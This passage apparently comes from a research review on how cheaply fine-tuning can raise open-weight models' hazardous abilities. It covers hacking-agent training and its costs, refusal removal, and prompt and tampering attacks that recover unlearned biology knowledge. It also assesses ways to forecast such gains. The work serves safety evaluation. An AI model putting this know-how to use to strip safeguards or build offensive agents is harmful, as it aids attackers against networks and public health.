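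The other open-weight models may also be capable of more than the tests showed, since Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune them. They acknowledge that they underestimate what those models could do at worst. They compared a carefully fine-tuned gpt-oss that had a browser with models that had neither fine-tuning nor a browser, so the results can't be used to rank the models by maximum capability. The comparison is still cautious for OpenAI's purpose, because if another model matches gpt-oss despite those disadvantages, gpt-oss probably adds little to what attackers could already get.

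### What eight processor-hours can buy

At the opposite extreme from OpenAI's test, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) considers an attacker with eight hours on an H100 processor, which would cost about $24 at the price used above. The attacker wants to improve a hacking agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and read the results. The attacker can use the eight hours to improve the agent beforehand or to run it for longer on the task.

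The basic agent solved an average of 58% of the test exercises in InterCode CTF, a capture-the-flag collection, with one attempt at each. The study then tried several ways of improving the agent, including self-training, in which the model learns from its own output, and repeated revision of the agent's workflow. It selected the best result each method achieved within the eight hours. Even this small budget improved the agent significantly.

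The gains were especially large in non-stateful environments, where earlier attempts leave no lasting effects. A person trying to crack a copied file can retry without limit. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert a defender, so extra attempts help much less. *Dynamic Risk Assessments* recommends assessing the two settings separately.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least 40,000 times as much money as the smaller study did, yet found almost no gain in hacking ability. The results may differ partly because OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, so its score before fine-tuning already included much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Its model had also been trained extensively to use tools, and the professional challenges were probably harder. Still, the smaller study shows that an evaluator can't assume cheap improvements are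 negligible.

It also shows why the cost of an attack should include running the model. As an invented example, suppose each attempt takes 0.1 processor-hours and succeeds 10% of the time, and that six hours of fine-tuning would raise the success rate to 20%. The attacker has many targets and tries each once. With a total budget of B hours, the expected number of successes is

without fine-tuning: 10 × B × 0.1 = B

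with fine-tuning: 10 × (B − 6) × 0.2 = 2 × (B − 6).

With 12 hours, the attacker gets the same number of successes with or without fine-tuning. With eight hours, the attacker gets eight successes without fine-tuning and four with it. With 80 hours, the attacker gets 80 without it and 148 with it. An evaluator who counted only the training compute would miss that the same six hours of fine-tuning can lower one attacker's total and raise another's.

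### Reading the whole curve

OpenAI's result is close to a single point at the far right of a capability-per-compute curve. The full curve would also show how much of the gain someone could get for $100. Two invented models, P and Q, illustrate the difference between having that point and having the full curve. Each score is the best an evaluator found at that price.

| Spent on fine-tuning | Model P | Model Q |
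|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| $100 | 66% | 35% |
| $10,000 | 69% | 50% |
| $1 million | 70% | 70% |

If harm becomes possible at a score of 60%, a hobbyist can fine-tune P to that level, but doing the same with Q costs about $100,000 (interpolating between the last two rows on a logarithmic scale). The scores at $1 million alone would make the two models look equally dangerous.

With costs on a logarithmic scale, the slope is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in spending:

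slope = (later score − earlier score) ÷ log₁₀(later cost ÷ earlier cost).

Between $10,000 and $1 million, each tenfold increase in spending raises P's score by 0.5 percentage points and Q's by 10. These slopes give some idea of how quickly the evaluator's conclusion will go out of date. If the same training became ten times cheaper, P would gain almost nothing at the larger budgets, while Q would reach 70% for $100,000 and, if the trend continued, 80% for $1 million. The two curves meet at $1 million, where the test stopped, so reporting a tie would conceal that Q was about to overtake P.

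Scores can level off for several reasons. The model may be close to the highest possible score, or it may have learned everything the training data can teach. The attack may also have the wrong settings, as when a low learning rate made RMU appear to withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps. To tell these apart, the evaluator can try a harder test, new data and other settings. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* recommends that evaluators show that performance has actually stopped improving.

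A curve that is flat at zero is harder to interpret. On a cyber range, a model that completes nine of ten steps gets the same score as one that completes none, so it could improve a lot before the curve moved. Partial credit would reveal this progress, and the version of each test with hints would reveal it less precisely.

An evaluator who is already paying for an expensive fine-tuning run can plot an approximate curve of capability against budget at little extra cost, by saving the model at intervals and testing each copy. The early copies tend to understate what a small budget can achieve, because the settings that suit a long run are rarely the best for a short one. The evaluator should add a few short runs with their own settings to correct for this. The curve should also show where the model stops refusing, because otherwise a jump in compliance looks like rapid learning.

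Wallace and colleagues published part of such a curve for gpt-oss, plotting its score on the long-form biology questions against training steps. But they gave no compute figure for their runs, so nobody can convert the steps into a cost. The cost may well have been far below the seven-figure budget they allowed the attacker. Most of the improvement in biology came from the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. The released model could already browse, and other researchers have removed refusals from smaller models with modest fine-tuning. An attacker with a few hundred dollars might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement.

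## Does fine-tuning restore hazardous knowledge faster than long-horizon skill, and why?

Fine-tuning seems to quickly restore knowledge that a developer has only hidden, but the evidence is much weaker that it can quickly teach a model knowledge it never had. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss seems to support the claim that fine-tuning does little for long-horizon skill, the ability to complete a task made of many dependent steps. That would reassure developers, but several studies have cheaply raised the hacking skill of open models.

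### What went wrong in the hacking attempts

Refusal removal and web browsing accounted for most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Neither helped its hacking, for which browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the hacking failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged its tools' time limits, wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with the format of tool calls, dropped promising approaches too early, and sometimes guessed the answer instead of continuing. It also made poor use of the hints on the cyber ranges. These weaknesses would hurt it on almost any long computer task. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general abilities, so the team was not surprised that further training on hacking exercises added little.

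This is weak evidence about knowledge and skill, because neither refusal removal nor browsing puts knowledge back into the weights. Without those advantages, the gain in biology might have been as small as the gain in hacking. The model's lasting weakness at debugging protocols also doesn't fit the claim, because those questions call for one short answer rather than a long chain of steps.

The scoring also differed, because the long-form biology questions had detailed marking rubrics, while a hacking attempt either captured the flag or scored nothing. A fairer comparison would start from a version of the model that no longer refuses, give it equally useful tools in both subjects, use the same compute for each, and choose tests that leave equal room to improve.

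### Hidden facts and absent facts

Deeb and Roger showed that a short fine-tuning run can recover facts that unlearning has only hidden. Teaching a model facts it never learned takes much longer.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, on mixtures of facts it knew and facts it probably didn't. To sort the facts, they first asked the model questions such as where a place is located or who founded an organisation. They put each question in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers to each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

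The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. It did best on new questions after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Training for 50 passes taught it the rest but weakened its recall of facts it already knew. After brief training on unknown facts alone, the model could still answer 95.6% of questions about the facts it had known best, but after 50 passes it could answer only 55.8%.

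Learning some absent facts also didn't teach the model others. Even after 50 passes, it correctly answered only 3.2% of the test questions about other unknown facts. This figure isn't directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of 88% or more, because those are ratios of scores on multiple-choice questions, while Gekhman and colleagues required the exact answer. But the contrast fits the idea that fine-tuning can uncover stored facts but has to teach absent ones individually.

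A more controlled experiment points to the same conclusion. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew which facts each model had seen. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Progress then stalled while the models developed internal circuits for recalling facts about a particular person, and they learned the individual facts only after that. A pretrained language model already has such circuits, which should make new facts easier to learn. But when the researchers fine-tuned their models on new people, the training quickly corrupted what the models remembered about the old ones.

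An attacker who wants to add many absent facts therefore risks damaging the knowledge that makes the model useful. Mixing old material into the training data might limit the damage. The slow learning of absent facts also fits the slow recovery of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The claim that fine-tuning restores knowledge quickly applies only to knowledge that is hidden in the model rather than absent from it.

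### How much one example can teach

Long-horizon skill is at a disadvantage because people often train it by trial and error, which yields very little information per attempt. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines, 2025) compares this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning in bits. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model on every token. Typical training text has a loss of around one bit per token, so a 1,000-token example carries at most about 1,000 bits.

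In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the usual kind for language models, the model makes an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens and then gets a single score. Training makes everything in the attempt more or less likely, in proportion to the advantage, which is how far the score exceeds the average for that task. The model produced the attempt before it got the score, so only the advantage carries new information about what earns a reward. This gives a limit:

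information per attempt ≤ entropy of the advantage.

If the score is pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the limit in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time, and zero when it never passes. An attempt also takes far more compute than a passage of text. The essay *bits per sample* combines the two handicaps in one equation:

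bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample.

Thinking Machines suggests that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A model also trained to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each attempt.

The limit alone can't explain the gpt-oss results, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning for biology as well as for hacking. It is also easy to overestimate how many bits a model needs, because many of the bits in a passage of text concern its exact wording, while a single bit of reward can favour a strategy the model already sometimes uses. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works well in practice, although calculations like these suggest it should teach very little.

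Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, provide a good example of how far a few bits can go. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer starting from an ordinary user account. The model first learned from demonstrations, which brought its success rate to 76% on practice systems it had not seen. They then tried reinforcement learning with a reward based almost entirely on success or failure. After 200 steps, the model succeeded 88% of the time. If each step used 80 attempts, the model learned this from about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. (The 88% is probably slightly too high, since it comes from 100 runs and the team picked the best of several saved versions.)

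Here the model could already do the task three times out of four. If it had never succeeded, the same 16,000 attempts would have taught it nothing, which is why Normann and colleagues began with demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning also seems better at teaching a model to use knowledge than at adding it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a security model before and after this stage of training. The model's scores rose by 6 to 10 points on three security tests that rely heavily on reasoning. On two tests of security knowledge, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.5. This is nearly the reverse of the original claim, although the tests involved reasoning about single questions, not carrying out long tasks.

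### Thirty steps in a row

Long tasks are also harder because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole attempt. Then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ.

The table applies this to a task with 30 steps. The last column gives the most information one pass-or-fail attempt can provide, calculated with the formula for H(p).

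| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 4% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 21% | 0.75 |
| 97% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning can appear to do nothing for long-horizon skill partly because a model must get many steps right to complete a task. On a 30-step task with independent errors, raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% is a large improvement, but it raises the success rate only from about 0.1% to 4%.

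The same arithmetic can turn a small improvement into a sudden jump. Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 97% raises success on the whole task from 4% to 40%. If an evaluator runs a model with 90% per-step reliability 30 times, there is a 27% chance that every run fails and the evaluator reports a score of zero. After a little more training, the same model might succeed in 12 runs out of 30. gpt-oss scored zero on the cyber ranges, and it may have been close to such a jump or far from it.

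Reinforcement learning on long tasks may therefore start slowly and then speed up. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time learns almost nothing from each attempt, because nearly all attempts fail. At 95% per step, each attempt can provide more than fifty times as much information.

The formula underestimates success on real tasks, because a model can often notice a mistake and try something else. If a model with 90% reliability per step learns to repair 70% of its mistakes, only 3% of steps end in an unrepaired mistake, and it completes the 30-step task 40% of the time. In the experiments by Normann and colleagues, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 gained administrator rights in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds of commands, and in 92.5% within 60. The extra rounds would have helped much less if every mistake had ended the run. Several of gpt-oss's failures, such as abandoning promising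 approaches, came from not persisting or recovering. The formula is more accurate on a live network, where a mistake can end the attempt.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercially available models on ten realistic hacking exercises, with partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The models did worst on exercises that required unusual discoveries or adapting over a longer period. This supports the view that long tasks are harder, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would help.

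Partial credit can also improve training. *Mastermind* (2026) rewards a model for reaching intermediate milestones in reproducing software vulnerabilities. With five possible scores instead of two, the most information each attempt's score can provide rises from 1 bit to 2.3 bits. More importantly, the model can learn from attempts that all fall short of the goal, provided some get further than others. But some tasks have no milestones that a program can check. Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate progress, but had no reliable way to measure it across different kinds of weakness.

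### Training on hacking exercises

The remaining explanation for slow progress in hacking is a shortage of demonstrations. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Zero* that organisers of hacking competitions often keep the target systems running only briefly. Competitors publish accounts of their solutions, but seldom the full sequence of commands and responses that a model could imitate. The team used language models to simulate these sequences from the published accounts, then fine-tuned several open models on 9,464 simulated sequences.

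In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team rebuilt hundreds of exercises as working systems and trained models on just 486 successful runs. *CyberForge* (2026) reports similar training of Google's Gemma 4 models on demonstrations from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table lists these results alongside those of Normann and colleagues. The tests differ in difficulty, so gains on one aren't comparable with gains on another.

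| Study | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3-32B | 323 capture-the-flag exercises | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | the same exercises | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Normann and colleagues, demonstrations only | Qwen3 4B | 12 Linux scenarios, 10 runs each | 40.8% | 79.2% |
| Normann and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | Qwen3 4B | the same scenarios | 40.8% | 93.3% |
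| *CyberForge* | Gemma 4 12B | SEC-bench, security flaws in real software | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| *CyberForge* | Gemma 4 31B | SEC-bench | 58.0% | 72.7% |

These results show that fine-tuning can teach hacking. In *Cyber-Zero*, fine-tuning raised the number of exercises the model solved from 71 to 108. Most were at high-school or university level, but the model also solved seven of the 40 professional ones, up from two.

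The training was cheap. Normann and colleagues estimate that theirs cost $121. The CTF-Dojo data excluded runs longer than 32,768 tokens, so it came to at most 32 million tokens over two passes. The usual rule is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 17 hours, which costs about $50 at $3 an hour. The same calculation gives at most $1,000 for *Cyber-Zero*. These two calculations exclude the cost of producing the demonstrations and of unsuccessful experiments.

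Zhuo and colleagues describe the improvement from 0 to 486 runs as nearly linear, but *Cyber-Zero* used almost twenty times as many demonstrations and scored only 1.5 points higher. Either the benefit of extra data soon shrinks or simulated sessions teach less than real ones, and probably both.

Some of the gains have little to do with hacking. Zhuo and colleagues also tested a model with 7 billion weights that another group had specialised for software engineering. It solved none of the exercises, mainly because it failed to follow the instructions. After training on the hacking demonstrations, it solved 16.7%, almost exactly the same as an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size after the same training. Much of this gain must have come from learning to follow instructions. The measured gain also depends on the prompt. In a later check by Normann and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3 4B succeeded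 in 42.1% of runs with a detailed prompt but only 21.7% with a minimal one, while the fully trained model stayed at about 90% with either.

The tasks were also fairly short. *Cyber-Zero* and CTF-Dojo capped each attempt at 40 turns, and Normann and colleagues mainly measured success within 20 rounds. An intrusion into a company's network could take far more. If any mistake ended the attempt, a model that completes 93% of 20-step tasks would complete only about half of 200-step tasks at the same error rate per step.

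The fully trained Qwen3 4B's failures on one scenario complicate the distinction between knowledge and skill. The scenario involved a weakness in the use of Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, and Normann and colleagues had deliberately left that kind of weakness out of training. The model solved all 110 runs on the other eleven scenarios but only two out of ten on this one. In the eight failed runs, it recognised the weakness but did not manage to exploit it. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the special training, succeeded in all ten runs. The team suspects that the small model had not learned enough about Docker in pretraining. If so, practice had given it persistence and a routine, but it still lacked the necessary knowledge. One scenario can't settle this, especially since the model also had no practice with that kind of weakness.

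Whether a model already has some form of an ability is a better predictor of how hard it is to fine-tune that ability into the model than whether the ability is knowledge or skill. Deeb and Roger restored most of their suppressed facts with probably well under a million tokens of training. CTF-Dojo raised a hacking score by ten points with at most 32 million tokens, starting from a model that could already solve some exercises. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens without restoring the knowledge they had filtered out. The models, tests and thresholds differ, so these figures give only a rough ordering.

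### Better agents

Open models are improving at long tasks even without fine-tuning by attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap on cyber tasks between human experts, closed models and open-weight models as "real but narrowing". This improvement has two opposing effects on how much fine-tuning can add. A model with better general abilities makes fewer basic mistakes for fine-tuning to correct, which is how Wallace and colleagues explain the poor result with gpt-oss. But it also succeeds more often, so each attempt provides more information for reinforcement learning, and small gains per step have a larger effect on the whole task.

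*CyberForge* has some evidence for the second effect. On SEC-bench, Gemma 4 31B started far ahead of the 12B version and still gained more, 14.7 points against 8.0. It gained 6.7 points even when trained only on its own successful work. The pattern did not hold on PatchEval, which tests programming languages that the training had not covered. The larger model gained only 2.6 points on the strict measure, while the 12B version gained 8.9. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a point gained from 58% may mean something different from a point gained from 9%.

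For weaker models, a lack of agency may offer less protection than it seems to. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, cites an outside security company's finding that the models were of limited use for attacks, partly because they didn't produce structured output reliably enough to automate one. The developers saw no reason in these results to hold back the release. But trouble with formats and instructions may be among the easiest failures to correct, as the software-engineering model's rise from 0% to 16.7% suggests. The developers could check this by fine-tuning the models on harmless tasks that need structured output and then repeating the security test.

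Fine-tuning for skill may be unnecessary if a model can already carry out long intrusions. Someone who downloads such a model only has to remove its refusals, if it has any, which takes little training in any subject. The most informative test for this kind of model is to remove its refusals, without adding any hacking practice, and count how many long tasks it completes. This is also one of the cheapest tests to run.

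## Can the outcome be predicted from the unmodified model's behaviour and representations?

If evaluators could forecast the result of fine-tuning without fine-tuning the model, they would not have to run the attack, collect hazardous training data or create a more dangerous model. Such a forecast needs a pre-attack signal, which is anything measured on the unmodified model. Some signals predict fairly well which of two ordinary models will do better after harmless fine-tuning. They are much less trustworthy for models in which developers have suppressed knowledge, the models for which a forecast would be most useful.

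### Perplexity and solved examples

Developers already track perplexity during pretraining, and among models of different sizes, lower perplexity generally goes with better results after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether this also holds among models of the same size. They made 50 variants of a language model with a billion weights by training it on another 100 billion tokens with different data and objectives. They trained some variants to predict the next token, some to fill in missing passages, and others to do both.

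The team then fine-tuned the variants on three kinds of harmless task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked whether a signal measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted which variant did better afterwards. Besides perplexity, they tried few-shot scores, which measure how well a model answers when the prompt includes one or five solved examples, since a model that can pick up a task from its prompt may also learn it well from fine-tuning. The table shows how often each signal predicted the better variant on each fine-tuning task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

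| Signal before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity, missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense reasoning | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, documents supplied | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier combining all five | 75% | 73% | 75% |

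For the last row, the team trained a classifier on some of the variants and tested it on the others.

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, probably because the models were trained on a mix of objectives. Training a model to fill in missing passages tends to help it in later fine-tuning but doesn't teach it to predict the next token, so among these variants higher perplexity often went with better results after fine-tuning. An evaluator who used higher perplexity to predict better results would be right about two-thirds of the time, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that their classifier does something similar. But this reversed rule would fail among models that differ mainly in size, so an evaluator would need to know why the models differ before interpreting their perplexity.

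Few-shot scores on questions answered from memory were no better than guessing for predicting scores on the same questions after fine-tuning. The closest equivalent in a hazardous subject is a model's WMDP score before an attack. Among models of similar size, that score might also be of little use for predicting which one fine-tuning would improve most.

Accuracy also depended on how far apart the two variants' results were. The classifier was right only about half the time in the fifth of pairs with the closest results, compared with about 90% in the fifth with the widest gaps. The signals may therefore help a developer narrow down a long list of candidates, but not choose between two similar ones. They also predict only the score after a fixed fine-tuning procedure, not how many steps or tokens an attack would take.

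### Success in many attempts

For reinforcement learning, there is a clearer reason to expect the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts to be predictive. Training with pass-or-fail rewards can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose one model always solves 30% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both succeed on 30% of single attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model still solves only 30% of the problems, while the second solves practically all of them. Reinforcement learning would therefore have correct solutions to reward on practically every problem with the second model, but on only 30% of problems with the first.

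Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested success within 64 attempts as a predictor. They made 256 attempts at each problem and used the standard estimate

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)],

where n is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B on solved mathematics problems, then put each copy through reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of examples and passes through them. In another, they varied which examples they used, for instance only the shortest solutions.

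A higher score before reinforcement learning did not guarantee a higher score after it. Models trained for eight passes through the same examples scored better before reinforcement learning than models trained for two, but worse afterward. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly but left less room for later improvement.

The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each signal and the final score. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

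| Signal before reinforcement learning | Llama, amount of training varied | Mistral, amount of training varied | Llama, examples varied | Mistral, examples varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Success within 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Generalisation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |

Generalisation loss is a model's loss on unseen solutions from the same source as its training examples. It rises when the model starts to memorise those examples, and the models with the highest generalisation loss gained least from reinforcement learning. The losses of models trained on different datasets aren't comparable, because differences between the datasets also affect the loss.

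These correlations are much higher than those in Zeng and colleagues' study. Picking the better model in 77% of pairs corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.7, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. But rankings are easier to predict than scores. When the amount of training varied, success within 64 attempts explained only 57% of the variation in Mistral's final scores on average, and this figure changed a lot with the models used to fit the prediction. Kang and colleagues also left a third model, Qwen3 4B, out of the correlations. Its copies finished with almost the same score whatever supervised training they had received, so there was little variation to predict.

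The team measured both signals after supervised fine-tuning, so neither comes from an unmodified model. If an attacker starts with demonstrations, as Normann and colleagues did for hacking, the forecast is available only halfway through the attack. But most released chat models have already had supervised training from their developers, so an evaluator could remove such a model's refusals, measure its success within 64 attempts and try to forecast what reinforcement learning would add.

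The study covers only mathematics, and the results for gpt-oss are a reason for caution about applying its findings to hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss could solve most of the professional challenges with enough attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore had plenty of successes to reinforce, yet it hardly improved the model's score.

### Following an expert's solution

On the hardest tests, every model can fail even with many attempts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own, and measuring how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them in context. The test needs only one pass through each solution.

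They use ten measurements, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest, and eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. Each combination gives a score:

score = sum over tokens of (measurement × weight) ÷ sum of weights.

To combine the resulting 80 scores, the team trained a simple ranking program on four reasoning benchmarks and tested it on two others, repeating this for every four-and-two split of the six benchmarks. The 18 models came from six families and had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion weights. On the benchmarks left out, the predicted ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true one. The correlation was 0.36 when the models were ranked by their loss on general web text, and 0.54 when they were ranked by the best single score.

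The 0.81 may overstate how well the method would work on new models, because the team trained each ranking program on a random 60% of the models but tested it on all 18. Both baselines were based on loss. A ranking by average score on the four known benchmarks would be harder to beat, since a model that is good at one reasoning test is usually good at others.

More importantly for fine-tunability, the test predicts only what a model can do now, because Patel and colleagues did no fine-tuning between measuring the signal and measuring the benchmark score. In a separate experiment, they forecast later results from checkpoints saved early in a training run, but that requires starting the run. They also used very small models to predict which of two pretraining datasets would produce the better billion-weight model, and were right for more than 85% of pairs. This does forecast a training outcome,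 but for pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

The method might still be useful for tests like OpenAI's cyber ranges, where every model scored zero without hints. A model that gives high probability to an expert's steps may need less training to carry them out. Nobody has shown this for hacking, and Patel and colleagues did not test tasks in which a model takes actions. For the most dangerous tasks, somebody would also have to write the expert solutions, which would themselves be hazardous.

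### Reading the hidden layers

A model's internal activity may contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. An evaluator can look for it by training a probe, of the kind Voita and Titov used, on the activity in one layer. If the probe does well, the information is probably available to the rest of the model too.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, applied this to Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences with 7 billion weights. Its developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The model's ranking of mutations in human viruses by their effect had almost no correlation (0.034) with laboratory measurements. Earlier work had taken this poor performance as evidence that the filtering worked.

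Wei and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on 5,600 measurements and tested it on about 148,500 others. The probe did about as well as a model whose developers had not filtered its data. Fine-tuning the model for 2,000 steps also raised its own correlation to 0.164. This took 28.9 processor-hours, which would cost less than $90 at $3 an hour. Both results are still weak in absolute terms. In its summary of the study, Scale AI puts Evo 2's correlation at only about 0.2 and considers this far too low for reliable misuse.

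In this case, the probe predicted the result of fine-tuning better than the model's original output did. Testing whether this holds in general would take many models, each with a probe score and a result after the same attack. Part of the probe's performance may also come from what it learned from the 5,600 measurements rather than from the model's representations. Running the same probe on a model with random weights would show how much.

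The study also found that the effect of fine-tuning varies greatly with the target. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on close relatives of a virus species, it predicted that species as well as harmless sequences after 50 steps and less than one processor-hour. When they held out a whole genus, a broader group, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. A single measure of how much information about viruses Evo 2 contains could not have predicted all of these results.

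### Prompts that expose suppressed knowledge

Prompts can also reveal knowledge that an unlearned model appears to lack. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods by rewording the WMDP biology questions, adding solved examples, or putting irrelevant text before the questions. On the chat model Zephyr, RMU and ELM had both reduced accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. One of the prompt changes raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3% but had no comparable effect on any other method.

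Probes gave the same result. With the changed prompt, they recovered the right answers from the hidden layers of ELM's model but nothing useful from RMU's. Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM may only suppress knowledge, while RMU removes it more robustly.

Fine-tuning experiments contradict the second conclusion. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Rosati and colleagues' fastest attacks restored the ELM and RMU models in almost the same number of steps, even though the two methods had differed greatly when tested with prompts and probes.

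The way RMU works probably explains this. It mainly changes a few early layers. When the model processes hazardous text, later layers receive scrambled input, so they can't produce the right answer and a probe can't recover it from them. The weights that encode the facts may be almost intact. A few steps of fine-tuning can undo the scrambling without reteaching the facts.

### Does success with one attack predict success with another?

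Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of attacks on unlearned models, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved eight checkpoints from each. Adding one published TAR model gave them 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways and recorded how much its WMDP biology score rose. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself, by disturbing its internal activity, deleting some weights, or fine-tuning it on harmless or biology text.

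The results of the prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so a model that resisted one usually resisted the rest. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all eleven attacks. But the results of attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology text differed from those of the other attacks, and also differed considerably from one another.

Che and colleagues mainly studied whether tampering can predict the success of prompts that nobody has tried yet, and found that it helps. In one analysis, adding tampering results to a forecast based on prompt attacks raised its correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83. Forecasting fine-tunability requires the opposite, predicting the result of fine-tuning from prompts. The study's results for the best version from each method suggest that this doesn't work well.

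| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

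Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on other text, and PB&J removes selected patterns from the model's internal activity. If we leave out TAR, whose model had trouble writing fluently, the correlation between the last two columns is very close to zero. The score before the attack is no better a predictor, since the two models with the lowest starting scores ended with the highest. Seven models are too few to establish that the true correlation is zero, but these results don't support the idea that a model that resists prompts will also resist fine-tuning.

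The correlations across all 65 models may be misleadingly high, partly because many of the models are successive versions of the same model. The study also measured each attack by how many points it added, and a barely unlearned model has few points to regain under any attack. Differences in how far the unlearning had gone could therefore make the attacks look more closely related than they are.

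If a prompt recovers a model's suppressed knowledge, an evaluator can expect fine-tuning to recover at least as much. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. On 60 of them, it also did at least as well as a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Even when no prompt works, fine-tuning may still recover nearly everything.

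Forecasts also transferred poorly between tests. When Che and colleagues used attacks on WMDP to predict scores on the institute's own biology evaluation, most attacks added little predictive value beyond the WMDP score alone.

### Why a defence can break the correlation

Present ability and fine-tuned ability go together in ordinary models largely because both depend on what the model has already learned. A defence can change one without the other. As a rough sketch:

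present score = stored knowledge − suppression

score after fine-tuning = stored knowledge + what the attack teaches − effect of resistance

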